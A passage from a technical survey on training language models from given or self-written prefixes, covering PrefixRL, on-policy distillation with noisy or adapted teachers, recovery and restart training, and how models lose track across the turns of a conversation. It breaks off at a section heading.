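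The size of the KL term depends on μ. Setlur and colleagues point out that if μ is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, the KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find one. For a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the KL is 6.9. But the theorem's μ always writes the same stored answer, so its KL is the negative log-probability of that whole text under the starting model. If the starting model's average loss on the text is 0.3 per token (an invented figure), the KL is 3,000 for a 10,000-token answer, and the first term would need over 400 times as many rounds to shrink to the same size as with a KL of 6.9. The smaller KL would apply if training drew a fresh correct answer for every rollout instead of reusing one.

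Setlur and colleagues also prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can fail where PrefixRL succeeds. Their example is another search in which only one sequence of choices earns a reward. PrefixRL is given that sequence and learns it backwards from the end, as inverse reinforcement learning can when it starts from expert states. Next-token training on that sequence would also solve the task, so the example shows how much a stored solution can help, but not that PrefixRL is the best way to use one.

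### Training only from long openings

The complete method doesn't isolate transfer to the prompt alone, because a quarter of its training problems have no prefix. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which every training problem had a prefix, with lengths in a fixed range, and tested the policy on prefixes of every length, including zero. They call improvement from the prompt alone after training only on prefixed problems *back-generalization*.

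When the band included fairly short openings, accuracy rose first at lengths near the band, then at progressively shorter lengths, and finally from the prompt alone. When the band contained only very long openings, the improvement spread much more slowly, but after 800 training steps accuracy from the prompt alone had measurably improved. Accuracy from the prompt alone thus depends on how far from the prompt the policy starts during training, as the theoretical work on reset distributions would suggest, but the transfer is much greater than that work guarantees.

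The policy might have learned to copy the strategy in the stored openings. To check this, Setlur and colleagues trained on openings from a single stored answer to each of two hard problems and used keywords to track the model's strategy. For one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about which lists of numbers can be the friend counts of a group of people. About 90 percent of the model's continuations used the theorem at the start of training. It was a poor strategy for this problem, and its share fell steadily during training, while the share of continuations that mentioned a theorem by Dirichlet rose from under 2 percent.

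Answers that the model wrote from the prompt alone changed in the same way, even in their early parts, where the policy had never been trained on any tokens. So the policy had learned which strategy worked from the reward, rather than by imitating the opening. This suggests that flawed openings need not teach flawed habits, but the evidence comes from just two problems, and keywords identify strategies only crudely.

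Another experiment replaced the opening with a different problem, a question about friendships among 300 people with a full solution, and then asked a question about a sports league's schedule. Both questions are about networks in which every member needs the same number of connections. Training rewarded only the answer to the league question. Afterwards, the model solved the league question within four attempts 63 percent of the time and the friendship question, which it had never trained on directly, 60 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league question alone reached 18 percent and transferred little to the friendship question.

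The probability the model gave to the friendship solution in its context barely changed, so it hadn't memorised that text. It solved the problem in different words. When the context contained an unrelated geometry problem instead, the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. Transfer therefore seems to require that the given text and the model's own task call for similar reasoning.

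### Why a lookup table could not do this

Suppose a policy were a table with a separate row of next-token probabilities for each prefix. Training on rollouts that start after an opening s would change only the rows for s and its extensions, so the row for the bare prompt would stay the same. The policy could then do better from the prompt alone only when it happened to write s itself, as with the rare first word of the domino proof. If s is the first 40 percent of a 10,000-token answer and the average loss is 0.3 per token, the probability of that is exp(−1,200), which is practically zero. Even a perfect finish after s would then be of practically no use to a user who gives only the prompt.

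Setlur and colleagues call this explanation *stitching*, because the policy would have to reach the part it practised on its own and then join the two parts. They attribute the explanation to earlier work, including the paper on BREAD, a 2025 method that branches new rollouts from intermediate steps of an expert's solution. Stitching can explain gains when the openings are short or the model often writes something equivalent. But it can't explain why training on long openings changed the early parts of answers written from the prompt alone.

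A neural network uses the same parameters after every prefix, so an update that makes the model more likely to count connections in a network at token 5,000 can also make it more likely to do so at token 50. Setlur and colleagues speculate that long reasoning makes this transfer easier because models often start again in the middle of an answer. A restart would put the model in much the same situation as at the beginning, so training late in an answer would include some practice at openings.

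Training from given prefixes can also make a policy worse from the prompt alone, and a policy trained only on endings gets no reward signal to correct this. Whether the training helps depends on the model, the problems and the prefixes.

### Scores on new problems

The full version of PrefixRL, which also trains on problems without prefixes, improved scores on the original 1,000 problems from the prompt alone. Setlur and colleagues compared it with several alternatives that used the same total amount of computation, counting the computation needed to collect the stored answers toward PrefixRL's total. The strongest alternative, supervised fine-tuning on those answers followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, scored 45 points below PrefixRL with the Llama model and 30 points below it with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

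The gains carried over to problems outside the training set. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent, 12 points above the strongest alternative. On HMMT 2025, another competition, it rose from 29.2 to 49.4 percent. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 12 points correspond to three or four of them, but PrefixRL also did better than the alternatives on HMMT and on a set of 200 olympiad problems.

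The policy also trained on plain problems, so transfer is only part of the explanation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a problem contributes nothing when every attempt in a group fails, because the update depends on how each attempt scored relative to the group's average. Every attempt failed on a smaller share of plain problems with PrefixRL than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that training from prefixes enabled the policy to solve plain problems some of the time, and that training directly on those problems then produced some of the remaining improvement.

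Llama improved about as much with openings from Qwen as with its own, but Qwen improved less with openings from Llama, the weaker model. When Setlur and colleagues trained Llama only on problems prefixed with openings from Qwen's answers, it also improved on the plain problems if the openings varied enough in length. With mostly long openings from Qwen, Llama improved little from the prompt alone after 800 steps, whereas long openings of its own had eventually helped. Long openings seem to limit transfer more when they are less familiar to the model.

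### Where the gain disappeared

Other researchers have found no benefit from given prefixes unless the policy also trained on the prefix tokens. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) reports this for Prefix-RFT, which starts some rollouts from parts of demonstrations.

The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 45.4 on six benchmarks when it learned only from its own continuations, and 45.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method, which also trains on some of the demonstration's tokens, scored higher than both.

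Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, found much the same for agents, which act in an environment over many steps. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to craft objects in the text game TextCraft and follow instructions in the small grid world BabyAI. The researchers took a stronger model's completed runs on such tasks, cut them at up to three points, replayed the actions before each cut, and let the small model take over. Their baseline was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.

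In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took openings from a weaker model instead. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. One version used openings from the weaker model's correct answers, and another used openings from its incorrect ones. The table shows the scores from the prompt alone. In every row, the policy learned only from tokens it wrote itself.

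| Task | Openings | Ordinary GRPO | With openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Stronger model, successful | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| BabyAI | Stronger model, successful | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics, 4B model | Weaker model, correct | 39.6 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics, 8B model | Weaker model, correct | 43.0 | 39.6 |
| Mathematics, 4B model | Weaker model, incorrect | 39.6 | 42.2 |
| Mathematics, 8B model | Weaker model, incorrect | 43.0 | 44.9 |

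Successful openings made little difference to the agents' scores and lowered the scores in mathematics. When Wang and colleagues also trained on the stronger model's actions in the openings, the TextCraft score rose to 81.6. But supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's runs, without reinforcement learning, reached 83.9, so imitation could account for much of that gain.

PrefixRL may have succeeded where these methods failed partly because its problems were harder. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at each problem and learns only if some succeed and some fail. On a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts, all eight fail 99 percent of the time. If a good opening raises its success rate to 30 percent, all eight fail only 6 percent of the time, so the policy learns from nearly every group of attempts. On a problem it already solves 80 percent of the time, all eight succeed 17 percent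 of the time. If a good opening raises its success rate to 95 percent, all eight succeed 66 percent of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The Qwen3 models in the mathematics experiments could already solve about 70 percent of a standard set of competition problems before training, and correct openings would have made easy problems even easier.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Ordinary GRPO and training from replayed openings both failed all of the hardest TextCraft tasks, which need recipes four levels deep. The test seems to have included only three such tasks, though, since the only nonzero score any method got on them, 4.17 percent, is one success in 24 attempts. On recipes three levels deep, training from replayed openings scored 10 percent, compared with 18 percent for ordinary GRPO. The opening also decides much of what follows, as Sun and colleagues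 found for reasoning models, and a policy that always receives a good opening doesn't practice choosing one.

### Openings that contain mistakes

Incorrect openings make a problem harder, which explains why they could help on problems that were otherwise too easy. Xu and colleagues adjusted the length of the opening separately for each problem, starting at zero, lengthening it when the policy succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and shortening it when the policy succeeded less often. The policy learned to detect errors and try another approach. In one case, a faulty search in the opening gave 392 as the sum of the possible numbers of students in a school. The policy recalculated the range and found the right answer, 1,575.

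The same training worked for an agent that performs household tasks in a text environment, where the openings were a weaker model's first actions. The agent succeeded on 96.3 percent of tasks in familiar environments and 88.1 percent in new ones, compared with 80.7 and 79.9 percent under ordinary GRPO. In the test, the policy started each task from the beginning, so its practice at recovering from mistakes transferred to tasks where it was not given a mistake to recover from.

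It is less clear how much the content of the mistakes matters. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6 after ordinary GRPO, 40.5 after training from openings of random tokens, 40.7 after training from its own earlier errors, and 42.2 after training from the weaker model's errors. Some of the gain may come from disturbance of any kind, as it probably did in scheduled sampling, where random words also raised the caption scores. Differences of about one point could also be due to chance.

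### Shortening the opening during training

A *reverse curriculum* starts training near the end of a solution and moves the starting point back towards the prompt, so the policy gradually writes more of the solution itself. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for mathematics. The policy first receives all of the reasoning written by an expert model, DeepSeek-R1, and the share then falls along a smooth curve to 10 percent. Alongside these rollouts, the policy also attempts problems from the prompt alone.

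When the given opening was simply shortened over the course of training, a reverse curriculum, the completions stopped reaching correct answers, the model's output became increasingly random, and training collapsed. The best version saved before the collapse averaged 46.2 on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 45.5 of ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues prevented the collapse by replacing every failed completion with the expert's full answer, and the average rose to 49.1. Because this method also trains the policy on the expert's tokens, the result doesn't isolate the benefit of practice after given openings. A version that used the expert's full answers throughout reached 48.6, half a point below the version with the reverse curriculum.

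Zhong and colleagues also found that the policy gave clearly lower probabilities to the tokens it generated after an expert's opening than to those it generated from the prompt alone. They conclude that continuations of expert openings are in effect off-policy, even though the policy generated them, because it would rarely have produced those openings itself.

During training, the gap in accuracy between completions of given openings and attempts from the prompt alone narrowed. This could reflect transfer, but the openings were also getting shorter, which would narrow the gap even if the policy had learned nothing from them. A test with a fixed set of opening lengths, like the one Setlur and colleagues ran, avoids this problem.

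### Openings that people wrote

Of the experiments above, only the DR-PO experiments started from human text, and they involved short summaries and replies. In the mathematics and agent experiments, models wrote the openings. Setlur and colleagues mention two methods that build hints from human-written solutions, AdaBack and QuestA, but note that AdaBack is hard to scale to models that reason at great length.

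Training from the openings of human solutions may transfer less well to the prompt alone than training from the openings of a model's own solutions. Published proofs are short and polished, and rarely contain the false starts and restarts of a reasoning model's answer. If back-generalization depends on those restarts, as Setlur and colleagues speculate, a model that continues from a polished human opening would get less practice at anything resembling the start of an answer. Transfer was also weaker from long openings by another model family, and human text is probably less familiar to a model than another model's output. Human openings would still be the only ones available for problems that no model has solved.

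## Is it better to train on the model's own prefixes?

Training on prefixes the model didn't write helps some models when they start from the prompt alone and harms others. Having the model write every prefix itself avoids this risk. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer but gets only one score for it, and on hard problems almost every score is zero. In on-policy distillation, the model also writes the whole answer, but a stronger model supplies a training signal at every token.

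### On-policy distillation step by step

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete answer.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt and answer. At each position t, it gives its probabilities for the next token after the prefix sₜ, which is the prompt plus the student's first t − 1 tokens.
3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's after each of these prefixes.
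4. An update changes the student's parameters to reduce the loss, and the updated student writes the next answers.

The loss has two common forms. With π_T for the teacher, π for the student and v for a token in the vocabulary, they are

forward: L = E over answers by the student [ Σₜ Σᵥ π_T(v | sₜ) · log( π_T(v | sₜ) / π(v | sₜ) ) ]

reverse: L = E over answers by the student [ Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | sₜ) · log( π(v | sₜ) / π_T(v | sₜ) ) ]

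The forward loss is large when the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, and the reverse loss is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. Many systems compute the reverse loss over only the K tokens with the highest student probability, so that the teacher doesn't have to return a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position (*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, 2026).

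The update treats the student's text as fixed, so it ignores how each token changes later prefixes. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this token-level version myopic. In a sequence-level version, the update to each token also accounts for later disagreements between student and teacher, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-probability ratio as the reward.

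*Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces training on the model's own prefixes, for language models, to ImitKD, a 2020 method that queried the teacher on prefixes the student had written. GKD (2024) can mix the student's answers with stored ones. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 all included a stage of on-policy distillation alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

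### An expert that makes mistakes

If the teacher and the student have the same architecture, the theory of next-token training suggests that enough stored answers should do. In practice, on-policy distillation often works better even then. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain the discrepancy by supposing that the teacher makes mistakes that the student should not copy. At each step, the learner sees

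π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s),

where π* is the clean expert, ν is a source of noise and η is the share of tokens that come from the noise. The learner has access only to π_η, but its goal is to match π*.

In stored text, a wrong token becomes part of the prefix for everything after it. The rest of the answer shows how the expert continues after a mistake, and may contain no information about the correct path. With a noise rate of η per token, a stored answer of H tokens may be free of noise only with probability (1 − η)ᴴ, the same calculation as in LeCun's argument but applied to training data. If the learner writes the prefix and asks the expert for the next token, a mistake by the expert affects only that token, because it never enters the prefix.

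Sriraman and colleagues use this to bound the number of answers a learner needs. The table shows the bounds for η = 0.01, without constant factors. Its figures are to be multiplied by log|Π|/ε² for an arbitrary expert and by log|Π|/ε for a deterministic one, where Π is the set of candidate policies and ε is the acceptable squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert.

| Length of the answer | Any expert, stored answers | Any expert, learner's prefixes | Deterministic expert, stored answers | Deterministic expert, learner's prefixes |
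|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 175 | 10,200 | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.3 million | 1.0 million | 24,000 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 tokens | 54 billion | 4.1 million | 550 million | 1.02 |

The exponential growth for stored answers is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. For an arbitrary expert, the bound for the learner's own prefixes grows with H², so it is worse than the bound for stored answers at 100 tokens and becomes better only after about 900. The lower bound that the paper proves for this case is much smaller, so the true requirement may be too. For a deterministic expert, the bound in the last column doesn't depend on length. It holds even if the learner doesn't know the noise, as long as the noise is spread over many tokens and isn't too frequent.

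The first experiment illustrates the mechanism with a one-layer network that adds 31 random digits between 0 and 6 and writes the running total, modulo 7, after each one. The noisy expert replaces each total with a random digit 20 percent of the time, and after its first wrong total it writes only random digits. Because a random digit is sometimes right by chance, each total before the first error has an 82.9 percent chance of being correct. All 31 totals are correct in only 0.3 percent of the stored answers, or about 8,800 of the 3 million in the training set.

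With a clean expert, most methods learned the task, and next-token training on stored answers learned it fastest. With the noisy expert, next-token training learned nothing, and neither form of standard on-policy distillation learned anything even after more than a million interactions with the expert. The two variants that Sriraman and colleagues derived from their theory reached perfect accuracy.

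Their variants differ from standard distillation only in how the student generates answers during training. The student always takes the most likely token instead of sampling. A student that matches the noisy expert exactly gives the right total a probability of 0.829. If it samples, 17 percent of its totals are wrong, and its own prefixes go wrong as quickly as the stored ones. If it takes the most likely digit, it writes the right total every time. So the student needs to train on prefixes that it writes itself and that keep it where the expert's predictions are useful.

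The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher and a 270-million-parameter student that solved 9 percent of the problems before training. The teacher solved 59.9 percent with normal sampling. To make a noisy teacher, the researchers raised its temperature to 4, which flattened its probabilities so much that it solved none. With the normal teacher, every method that used the student's prefixes clearly beat next-token training. With the noisy teacher, only the reverse form of the new variant worked, and the other methods all scored zero. The student could evidently still learn from a teacher that solved no problems because raising the temperature doesn't change how the teacher ranks tokens.

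Both experiments use extreme noise, and the addition task is designed so that the expert becomes useless after one mistake. In the GSM8K experiment, the student is also much smaller than its teacher, so misspecification may explain part of the advantage over next-token training.

### When the teacher reads unfamiliar text

The noise model assumes that the expert's advice is equally reliable after every prefix, including ones the expert would never write. Real teachers are less reliable after some prefixes, as the tests with swapped openings and repetitive loops showed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured this drop in reliability for two pairs of models on problems from five mathematics competitions. They gave the teacher the problem and part of a student's answer, had it finish the answer, and checked the result.

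| Share of the student's answer given | 0% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as teacher | 61.0 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| Its student, Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher | 46.6 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Its student, with 1.5 billion parameters | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

The students' scores stay constant because a student continuing its own randomly chosen openings succeeds, on average, as often as it does from the prompt alone. The first teacher outscores its student by 48.5 points when both start from the prompt, but by only 9.9 points when 90 percent of the student's answer is already written.

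Part of this decline is inevitable, since a teacher that writes only the last tenth of an answer can't change much. The score at 25 percent is more informative, because the first teacher has already lost more than half of its lead with most of the answer still to come. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the teachers continue their own openings of the same length, so the decline may partly reflect the difficulty of continuing any partial solution. The drop in final accuracy also doesn't directly measure how bad the teacher's advice is at each token.

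Jiang and colleagues explain how such advice fails after a mistake. Suppose the student writes "12 × 7 = 94, so the total is 100". After "94", a good teacher might give a probability of 0.5 to "so", which continues the sentence, and 0.5 to "Wait", which starts a correction, while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward loss then pushes the student towards "Wait" about eleven times as hard as the reverse loss, because the reverse loss weights each token by the student's own probability. If the reverse loss is computed over only the student's K most likely tokens and "Wait" isn't among them, it has no term for "Wait" at all. The forward loss still includes the correction, but forcing the student towards a token it almost never uses can make training unstable.

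Neither form of the loss teaches the student how to finish the correction. After "Wait", the student would need to write "12 × 7 is 84". But its text is fixed and continues with "so", which means the teacher next predicts what follows "12 × 7 = 94, so". The teacher may predict "Wait" there as well, and again after the next word. The student can learn from this to write "Wait", which sometimes triggers a correction, but it is never trained on the tokens that come after "Wait".

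### Adapting the teacher

*Meet Students Where They Are* adapts the teacher to the student's text before distillation. Zhang and colleagues collect answers from the student, cut each at a random point between 1 and 90 percent of its length, and have the teacher finish them. They train the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and updating only on the tokens the teacher wrote. They then freeze the teacher and run ordinary on-policy distillation.

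This is dataset reset applied to the teacher. Distillation queries the teacher on this kind of prefix, so the usual worry about whether the training transfers to answering from the prompt alone doesn't arise. Given 90 percent of the student's answer, the first teacher finished 47.7 percent of the problems correctly after adaptation, up from 22.4 percent. The second rose from 36.5 to 43.8 percent.

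The same training transferred unevenly to answers written from the prompt alone. The first teacher's score fell from 61.0 to 54.4 percent, while the second's rose from 46.6 to 49.1 percent. Training that always starts from another model's flawed openings can therefore make a model worse at writing whole answers. Correct openings from a weaker model had the same effect in other mathematics experiments.

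The weaker first teacher still produced a better student. Ordinary distillation raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 12.5 to 31.5 percent, and distillation from the adapted teacher raised it to 35.3. A control teacher, given the same amount of reinforcement learning from the prompt alone, raised it only to 32.0, so most of the extra gain came from the prefixes. In the second pair, ordinary distillation barely helped (29.6 to 30.2), while the control teacher brought the student to 32.4 and the adapted teacher to 33.2. In a third pair, where the teacher was made by training the student with reinforcement learning, adaptation added 0.8 points, which Zhang and colleagues consider too small to count as an improvement. They ran each experiment once, so the 0.9-point advantage over the control in the second pair is also uncertain.

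A second round with fresh prefixes from the improved student raised the first student to 36.6. Fresh prefixes may help because distillation changes the student, so the initial prefixes gradually become outdated. But the second round also gave both models more training, and Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

A less expensive remedy is to ignore bad advice. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, check each of the student's answers and compute

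G = (1/|y|) · log[ π_T(y | x) / π(y | x) ],

which is positive if the whole answer is likelier under the teacher than under the student. They keep a correct answer only if G is at least zero and an incorrect one only if G is at most zero. The discarded answers are the ones where distillation would push the student towards a wrong answer or away from a right one. The method needs no additional samples, and it raised the average score on seven sets of mathematics problems from 40.7 to 45.9 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3 to 49.4 for one with 8 billion. The filter brings in a checker that ordinary distillation doesn't use, so some of the gain may come from knowing which answers are right, whatever the quality of the teacher's advice.

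Another option is to keep the teacher close to the student. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the teacher by training a copy of the student on material from finance, medicine or law, with a penalty for favouring tokens that the original model finds very unlikely. They then distil the teacher into the student on the student's own prefixes. Compared with direct fine-tuning on the same material, the student kept much of the gain in the specialist field and scored 4.8 to 5.0 points higher on tests of general ability. Li and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring model is not always the best teacher, because a student learns little when the teacher favours tokens that the student would almost never choose.

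### Rewriting the student's answer

Jiang and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and correct the text. The student writes an answer, the teacher reads the whole answer and writes an improved version, and the student trains on the improved version with the forward loss. At each token, the student sees only the prompt and the improved text so far. After "12 × 7 =", the next token in its training text is now "84", and the text after it builds on that result.

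The table shows average scores on five sets of competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Each average comes from the paper's separate results.

| What the student trained on | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 24.4 | 33.3 |
| Stored solutions, next-token training | 24.5 | 34.3 |
| Its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| Its own answers, with reinforcement learning and a checker | 26.1 | 37.1 |
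| Its own answers as rewritten by the teacher | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Training on the student's own answers beat training on stored solutions at both sizes. Ordinary distillation did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher, and rewriting beat reinforcement learning by less than a point. On programming tasks, rewriting did about as well as the other forms of distillation.

The method also works without a separate teacher. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewrote its own answers after reading the reference solution, and training on the rewrites raised its average score from 41.4 to 50.1. Distillation on the unrevised answers reached 47.2, and reinforcement learning reached 49.0.

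The rewritten text is no longer strictly the student's. Jiang and colleagues require only that the student give it a probability above zero, which a neural network does for any text, including a solution someone else wrote. How likely the text is under the student should matter instead, and having the teacher start from the student's answer probably makes it more likely. Sampling the student repeatedly and keeping only its correct answers would keep the text entirely the student's. But in their experiment, this took 7.8 times as long with eight attempts per problem and still did worse than rewriting.

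### Training a model to recover

Distillation depends on a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes. Reinforcement learning can train the model to recover from them without a teacher. In DenoiseRL, Xu and colleagues started rollouts from a weaker model's wrong answers. When given only the prompt, the resulting policies did better than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

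Xu and colleagues also measured how much different openings lowered the policy's accuracy relative to starting from the prompt alone. Wrong openings that the policy had written before training lowered it most, by 14.9 points on average, compared with 6.9 for the weaker model's openings and 1.9 for random tokens. The effect of the policy's own old openings faded quickly, however. After 1,000 training steps, they lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while the weaker model's openings still lowered it by 3.9. A model's own mistakes are therefore the most harmful at first, but another model's mistakes remain useful for practice longer.

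The length of the opening also matters. Openings that always covered 20 percent of the wrong answer raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 13.5 points over the untrained model, while adjusting the length for each problem raised it by 15.6 points. The policy also wrote longer answers during training, averaging 1,843 tokens compared with 974, and each training step took 1.37 times as long.

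In *Re2*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to abandon a bad start instead of repairing it. They first cut wrong answers off at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of their length and had the model continue. For most wrong answers, the chance of success had already fallen clearly by the 20 percent mark, much like the lock-in that Sun and colleagues found.

Their training method begins with eight complete answers by the model to each problem. It cuts each at a random point in its first 80 percent and samples eight continuations from every cut. A continuation earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the model may also ask to start again, for which it earns

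c · (1 − rᴿ) / (1 − r).

Here c is the share of continuations from the other openings that were correct, r is the share that ended in a restart request, and R is the maximum number of restarts, which is 5. The reward is the chance of eventually solving the problem after a restart. If 30 percent of the other continuations were correct and 20 percent ended in a restart request, the reward is 0.375, so restarting is the better choice whenever the model's chance of success from its current opening is below 37.5 percent.

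Training raised the share of answers containing a restart from 0.5 percent to over 30 percent, without any examples to imitate. On four sets of math problems and one set of science questions, five models averaged 2.7 to 5.8 points more than with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for the same number of tokens generated in training. The gain was largest on problems that the DAPO-trained model solved about half of the time, where accuracy rose from 51 to 82 percent. If the model detected every failure on these problems, accuracy would be 76 percent with one restart and 88 percent with two.

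Restarting an answer takes extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared both methods with the same number of samples, counting each restart as a sample and taking a majority vote. Their method was consistently better only above 64 samples, and it could be worse with few samples.

A restart deletes the flawed text, so the model can return to a prefix without the mistake. The model still needs to notice that its start is bad. This is easier than working out how to fix it, but it requires some ability to judge unfamiliar or mistaken text.

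### Choosing who writes the prefixes

When the stored answers are clean and the student can represent their source, next-token training is the better choice. It learned the addition task fastest. It also processes a whole stored text in one pass, while a model that writes its own prefixes must generate them one token at a time. In the GSM8K experiments, training on the student's prefixes took about 24 hours per run, compared with 3 hours for stored text. Sriraman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to their hardware setup, but some of it is inherent in generating prefixes.

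Training on the student's own prefixes becomes more attractive as answers get longer and the source becomes less reliable. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, the bounds for an arbitrary expert favour stored text for a 53-token summary and the student's prefixes for a reasoning answer of several thousand tokens. The bounds cross at 900 tokens, but this is only a rough guide because they are worst-case bounds with their constants omitted. There is also more reason to use the student's own prefixes when the student is much smaller than its source, because next-token training may then choose the wrong candidate.

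A teacher should be judged on the student's text. A developer can have the teacher finish the student's partial answers and compare its success rate with the student's own. In the second pair that Zhang and colleagues tested, the teacher's lead fell from 17 to 7 points, and ordinary distillation produced almost no gain. In such a case, if a checker is available, reinforcement learning with it may help more than distillation from the teacher, and the developer can also use the checker to adapt the teacher. Neither option works for open-ended writing, which no program can check, and there a teacher derived from the student looks safer than a stronger but unfamiliar one.

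Training on the student's own prefixes can also require less sampling. *Flash-OPD* (2026) points out that the teacher's signal at each position depends only on the text before it, so stopping an answer early loses the later signals but leaves the earlier ones intact. This fits Zu and colleagues' finding that the teacher's signal is most reliable near the beginning.

In pretraining, where texts are long and numerous, researchers mix human-written and self-generated prefixes. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues stored text from selected points for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the continuation. *PA1-OPD* (2026) has the student write only one token after a stored prefix. Extra computation is needed only when that token differs from the stored text, because ordinary training already covers the matches. A 1-billion-parameter student can then learn from a 7-billion-parameter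 teacher what to do immediately after it first departs from human text, but it gets no practice continuing longer stretches of its own writing, where errors could compound.

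## Does the same mismatch arise across the turns of a conversation?

A chat assistant's replies stay in the conversation, so when the model answers the user's third message, its prompt already contains two replies that it wrote. In training, those earlier replies often come from another model. Because they are part of the prompt, even reinforcement learning that starts from the prompt alone can train a model to continue text it didn't write.

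### Dialogues with fixed earlier replies

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference data are an example of how such prompts arise. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each of its turns, from the same model or from two different ones. They picked the more helpful and honest reply, or the more harmful one if their job was to provoke bad behaviour, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

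*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of training on these dialogues, which treats everything before the last reply as one long prompt and trains the model only on the last reply. The model may therefore learn to give a good fifth reply after four replies by other models, but in use the previous four replies are its own.

Inside a single answer, a new token only makes the prefix one token longer. In a conversation, the user reads the reply and reacts to it. Write xₕ for the user's messages, yₕ for the model's replies, sₕ for the conversation up to and including xₕ, and T for the probabilities of the user's messages. The probability of a conversation is then

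T(x₁) · π(y₁ | s₁) · T(x₂ | s₁, y₁) · π(y₂ | s₂) · …

Changing the policy π changes both the model's replies and the user's later messages. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the user's next message is probably a number. If the model guesses "an hour", the user's next message may be a complaint.

The factors for the user's turns cancel in the ratio of the probabilities that two policies assign to the same stored conversation, so coverage ratios like those in the DR-PO guarantee don't require a model of the user. But changing a reply in the middle of a stored conversation does require one, because the recording doesn't contain the user's reaction to the new reply.

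### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when a task arrives over several turns. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The correct answer is 5 hours. In the *sharded* version, a simulated user reveals at most one of these facts per turn. A model that learns the hourly rate and the target first may answer "3 hours", and that answer is still in its context when it learns about the melting.

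The researchers ran 600 tasks ten times on each of 15 models, and scores fell by 39 percent on average. GPT-4o's score on the mathematics problems fell from 93.8 to 67.9. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95 percent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

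| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece, then all pieces again in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Piece by piece, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |

In the third row, the last message contains everything in the second row's list, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The remaining difference is that the old conversation is still in the context. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their early answers. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a lack of ability.

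These experiments compare different ways of presenting a task, so they don't isolate the effect of the model's own replies. Isolating that effect requires keeping the user's messages the same and changing only the replies.

### Deleting the model's own replies

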